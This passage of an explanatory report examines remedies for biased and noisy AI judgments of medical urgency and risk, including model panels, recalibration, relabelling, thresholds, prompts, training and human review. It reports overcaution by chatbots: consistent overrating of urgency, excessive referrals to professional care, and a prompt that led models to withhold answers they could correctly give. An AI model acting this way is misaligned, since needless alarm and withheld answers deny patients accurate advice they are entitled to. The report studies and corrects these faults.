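The bias of a panel's average rating is the average of its members' biases, so a panel helps only if those biases differ. Because all 15 chatbots in the psychiatric test overrated urgency, averaging their answers would leave more bias than using only Grok-4, the least biased of them.

Averaging ratings from models with opposite biases can reduce the overall bias without making the advice safe. In the Nigerian fever test, averaging the ratings of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B would bring the overall bias fairly close to zero. But for the 77 emergencies that Llama underrated and Claude did not, the average rating would still be half a level too low.

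Panels do reduce noise, though by less than the number of models suggests. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives the variance of a panel's error as

ε(1 − ε)/K × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

where K is the number of models, ε is each model's chance of being wrong and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, nine models reduce the variance to a ninth. If the correlation is 0.44, they only halve it, as two independent models would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a real nine-model panel was worth about two independent votes, and that adding judges beyond five brought almost no benefit.

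*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so a panel of better models may cancel out fewer errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows this effect in a majority vote of 15 models, which was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

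Choosing models for their diversity helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), diverse panels gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on Humanity's Last Exam, but the diverse panels also left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer on that benchmark. These studies scored answers as right or wrong and did not test judgments about people's welfare, so they cannot show how much panels reduce a bias toward alarm or reassurance.

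### Recalibrating the estimates

Recalibration adjusts a system's stated probabilities to match what happened to earlier patients. The usual method, which *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) applies separately to each group of diagnoses, fits a straight line on the log-odds scale:

corrected log-odds = a + s × reported log-odds

The intercept *a* moves every estimate up or down, and the slope *s* spreads the estimates out or draws them together. The intercept alone can correct a uniform shift, but correcting compression requires a slope above 1. In the example below, one system doubles everyone's odds and another halves everyone's log-odds.

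| True risk | Shifted estimate | Corrected with a = −0.69 | Compressed estimate | Corrected with s = 2 | Compressed estimate, wrongly corrected with a = −0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 10% | 25% | 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 60% |

In a clinic where most patients have a low risk, compressed estimates are too high on average, so a developer could easily make the mistake in the last column and lower them all. This improves the estimates for most patients but gives a patient whose risk is 90% an estimate of 60%.

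Correcting compression also magnifies noise. A slope of 2 doubles every difference in log-odds, including those between runs, so it quadruples the variance between runs. Averaging four runs before applying the correction would offset this increase.

A model that detects weak pumping of the heart from electrical recordings had an error that was almost entirely an upward shift. In *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026), its predicted risk averaged 28.4% among 4,092 recordings, although only 8.7% came from patients with the condition. The calibration slope was 1.06, so the spread of the estimates was about right. The developers had deliberately trained the model on extra examples of the condition, which made the condition look more common than it was. Recalibration lowered the average to 8.6% without changing how the model ranked patients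 or which ones it flagged.

Corrections need to be fitted to local outcomes because the same model can be wrong in different ways from place to place. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) tested a model of appendicitis risk in children on two groups of patients. For one group, the correction had an intercept of −2.94 and a slope of 1.11, so a reported risk of 50% should have been about 5%. For the other, the intercept was −0.06 and the slope was 0.51, so the estimates were too extreme and a reported 90% should have been about 74%. Applying the first group's correction to the second group would have changed a reported 90% to 38%.

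Collecting enough outcomes takes time. If 8% of patients have the outcome, 500 patients provide about 40 cases, and the intercept has a standard error of at least 0.16. The corrected odds could still be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.4. Successful treatment can also make correct estimates look too high, and recalibrating to those outcomes would bias the estimates toward reassurance.

A model update can make an old correction harmful. If a hospital subtracted 0.61 levels from Gemini 2.5 Pro's psychiatric ratings to correct them, and kept doing so after switching to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which overestimates by 0.33 levels, the corrected ratings would be 0.28 levels too low.

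### Relabelling a chatbot's answers

An evaluator can also recalibrate urgency levels directly. If a chatbot usually says "within 24–48 hours" when the right answer is "within a week", a hospital could treat the first answer as the second. Weilnhammer and colleagues fitted rules of this kind to each chatbot's answers to messages that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, keeping the levels in the same order. They then applied the rules, unchanged, to answers to messages that GPT-5.4 had written about the same cases.

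Average accuracy on the second set of messages rose from 51.4% to 68.2%. All 13 chatbots still available for the test became more accurate, and none caught fewer emergencies. The rules worked because the chatbots ranked the cases much better than they labelled them. Their rank correlations with the intended levels were between 0.79 and 0.87, while their raw accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%.

This is the most direct evidence that a simple correction can reduce a bias toward alarm in judgments of urgency. However, the test messages were new wordings of the same 112 cases, so the test does not show how well the rules would work on other patients. The test also had equal numbers of cases at each level, so the most accurate rule could be different in a clinic where most cases are mild.

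Relabelling can move or merge a chatbot's answers but cannot split them. If a chatbot says "emergency" both for patients who need help now and for those who could wait a day, no relabelling rule can separate the two groups. A hospital that preferred the clinicians' more cautious ratings to the intended levels would need to fit different rules.

### Thresholds set outside the model

An institution can keep biased estimates and change the threshold at which it acts on them. If a system doubles everyone's odds, a hospital that considers a missed case ten times as bad as a false alarm can still make the right decisions by acting on reported risks above 16.7% instead of 9.1%. The hospital does not need to know that the odds are doubled. Its doctors can review a sample of local cases, and it can choose the threshold that would have led to the least harm in that sample, counting each missed case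 as ten false alarms.

*DIASENTINEL* (2026), a diabetes screening system that uses a language model, combines both methods. Recalibration lowered its average predicted risk of diabetes within a year from 21.3% to 6.0%, which matched the observed rate. The developers then used a separate set of cases to choose thresholds outside the model. People with a predicted risk of at least 5.6% count as high risk. This threshold caught 72% of those who developed diabetes and wrongly flagged 38% of those who did not. The medium-risk threshold of 3.5% catches at least 90% of those who develop diabetes.

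The developers chose 5.6% by maximising Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. Under the threshold rule, this choice implies that a missed case is about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. An institution that disagrees with that ratio should choose another threshold.

A threshold chosen from a small sample is unreliable. If a threshold catches 36 of 40 emergencies, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate runs from about 77% to 96%. Moving the threshold does not reduce noise, so patients near it may still get different advice on different runs. It also leaves the reported probabilities wrong for any other purpose.

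### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest correction to try. Stating a cost ratio in the prompt can change a model's decisions, as described earlier. Another option is to ask the model to reason differently before it answers.

#### Asking whether the evidence is sufficient

Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt that tells a model to list the evidence it has and lacks, judge whether it has enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it does not. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each answered 300 clinical questions with this prompt and with an ordinary one. An automated judge, GPT-5.4-nano, checked the answers for "unsafe overconfidence", meaning a definite answer without enough information.

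GPT-5.4-nano, the original judge, found unsafe overconfidence in 49.3% of answers to the ordinary prompt and 24.7% of answers to the new one, a fall of 24.7 points before rounding. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers, the fall was only 13.1 points. GPT-5.4-nano was far stricter, and in a yes-or-no judgment a difference in strictness does not cancel out when the two prompts are compared, because a stricter judge marks more answers as failures to begin with. Clinicians reviewed 46 answers that GPT-5.4-nano had rated unsafe and Claude had rated safe, and agreed with Claude on all 46.

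Both judges found the benefit, so its direction was real. When Afrasyab kept the prompt's headings but told models to commit to an answer, GPT-5.4-nano rated 79.8% of answers unsafe, so its ratings did not depend only on the format. Models also asked for missing information in 63.8% of answers, up from 10.6%.

However, the prompt made models withhold answers they could have given. On 330 cases with complete information, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. The loss was 2 points for GPT-5.5, 7 for Claude, 10 for Grok 4.3 and 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. (The simple average of these losses is 19 points, so Gemini must have accounted for nearly half of the 330 cases.) The test covered clinical advice but did not measure whether errors leaned toward alarm or reassurance, and a model can be overconfident in either direction.

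#### Imitating how people decide

A second kind of prompt did reduce a bias toward recommending too much care. Kopka and Feufel, in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (2026), gave ten ChatGPT models 45 real cases from a website where people ask doctors for advice. One prompt told the model to match the case to a typical one, imagine carrying out the usual decision and check whether it would work. Another told the model to interpret the case, look for facts that did not fit and revise the interpretation if necessary. Both prompts come from research on how people make decisions under uncertainty.

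| | Ordinary prompt | Typical-case prompt | Interpretation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases correct | 63.3% | 67.6% | 66.7% |
| Self-care cases correct | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.6% |
| Non-emergency cases correct | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| Agreement between runs (median kappa) | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

With the typical-case prompt, the models more often said that a person could stay at home, but their answers did not become more consistent. GPT-4.1 never recommended self-care correctly with the ordinary prompt and did so 43.8% of the time with the typical-case prompt, but its agreement between runs fell from 0.96 to 0.78. A model that nearly always tells people to see a doctor is very consistent, so reducing its bias can make it noisier.

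The prompts did little for GPT-5.2. With the ordinary prompt, its reasoning version classified only 0.8% of self-care cases correctly, compared with 16.9% for GPT-5.1, and neither new prompt helped. Kopka and Feufel suggest that OpenAI's update shifted the model toward recommending professional care. The test included only two emergency cases, too few to show that the prompts are safe for people in serious danger.

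### Training for calibration or a chosen risk level

Some kinds of training damage calibration, but a different reward can improve it. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first told a model how confident it had to be before answering. At a required confidence of 90%, a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned nothing and a wrong answer lost 9 points. The model refused to answer about equally often whatever the requirement, and sometimes refused even when wrong answers lost no points.

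A second method asked the model to state its confidence *p* with each answer and applied the threshold afterwards. The reward was 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is q, the expected reward is

2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

so the model does best by reporting p = q. With a true chance of 60%, reporting 90% and reporting 30% both lose 0.09 points, so the reward favours neither exaggeration nor understatement. By the error identity, the average loss over many runs is the squared bias plus the variance. In principle, this reward therefore discourages bias and noise equally.

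On a 2024 mathematics competition, calibration error was 0.03 after this training, compared with 0.22 for a copy trained only to give correct answers. The improvement partly carried over to factual questions, where the error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, but that still leaves a very large average gap of 46 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The study did not test judgments about people's welfare. Training for those judgments would need outcomes or trusted labels to serve as the correct answers, and a model trained on overcautious labels would learn to be overcautious.

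In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model whose caution a user can adjust by setting a number, α. Ordinary RLHF maximises the average reward over all answers, while this method maximises it over the worst fraction α of them, such as the worst fifth when α is 0.2. A small set of extra parameters changes the model's behaviour according to α.

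The model, which had only 70 million parameters, almost matched separate models trained for each setting. On a test of harmful replies, the worst fifth of its answers had an average safety score of 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained only for that setting. The untrained model scored 0.98 when the prompt stated the risk level. The method also worked at settings between those used in training.

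Such a control could let a hospital choose how cautious a system should be without retraining it. But Liu and colleagues tested theirs on film reviews, toxic text and harmful replies, not on estimates of risk to a patient. Their setting determines how much weight training gives to the worst answers, not how missed cases are weighed against false alarms. If the reward penalized only missed emergencies, a more cautious setting could produce a strong bias toward alarm.

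### Human review

A human reviewer can reduce both bias and noise if they judge independently. Suppose the final rating is the average of the system's rating and the reviewer's, each with a variance of 0.36. If the system rates 0.5 points too high and the reviewer is unbiased, the average has a bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.18. If the reviewer has come to share the system's bias, the variance is still 0.18 but the bias remains 0.5.

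A steady bias is also harder to notice than an occasional odd rating, because no rating stands out when all of them are half a level too high. In one randomised experiment, clinicians diagnosed hospital patients with help from AI models, some of them deliberately biased. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. Showing them how the AI had reached its conclusion reduced the loss only to about 9 points.

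People can keep an AI's bias after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants did a simulated diagnostic task with a biased AI's help and then without it, and they kept making the AI's errors on their own. If a hospital's reviewers had picked up its system's bias in this way, they might find nothing wrong when they checked the system for bias.

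Reviewers do not reliably catch scattered errors either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The suggestions did not come from a working product, and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, so radiologists could defer much more or much less in ordinary practice.

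*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign of such deference in a trial with real patients. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of physicians who had not. This suggests that physicians did not copy the assessment wholesale, but the comparison did not test what they do when the chatbot is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that over-reliance seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

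*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but the doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone. An institution can keep some human judgments independent of the AI by having reviewers rate a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answer. It can then compare both sets of ratings with later outcomes. If the system's ratings prove to be half a level too high, telling reviewers so would give them a specific error to correct.

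### Comparison of remedies

| Remedy | Effect on bias | Effect on noise | Data needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging repeated runs | none; a majority vote can strengthen it | reduces differences between runs | none | makes a biased answer more consistent |
| Panel of models | gives the average of the models' biases | reduces differences between models, less if errors are shared | none to combine; labels to check for shared errors | models make the same mistakes |
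| Recalibration | removes a uniform shift or compression | a slope above 1 magnifies it, a slope below 1 shrinks it | local outcomes, collected again after updates | correction does not fit new patients or a new model |
| Relabelling | reduces it if the chatbot ranks cases well | little | labelled cases at every level | cannot separate cases that get the same answer |
| Threshold set outside the model | offsets its effect on decisions, not on estimates | none | locally reviewed cases and an agreed cost ratio | too few serious cases to set it reliably |
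| Evidence-sufficiency prompt | direction not measured | not established | clinicians' ratings to check the automated judge | withholds answers the model could give |
| Prompts modelled on human decisions | reduced excessive referrals in most models | none, or an increase | labelled cases for each model version | no benefit after a model update |
| Rewards for calibrated confidence | should reduce it if the labels are unbiased | should reduce it | many outcomes or trusted labels | untested on welfare; may learn the labels' bias |
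| Fine-tuning with an adjustable risk level | depends on what the reward penalises | should make very bad answers rarer | a reward that scores both kinds of error | untested on welfare; caution may become alarm |
| Human review | reduces it if the reviewer is independent | reduces it if the reviewer notices errors | ratings made without AI, and outcomes | reviewer adopts the system's errors |
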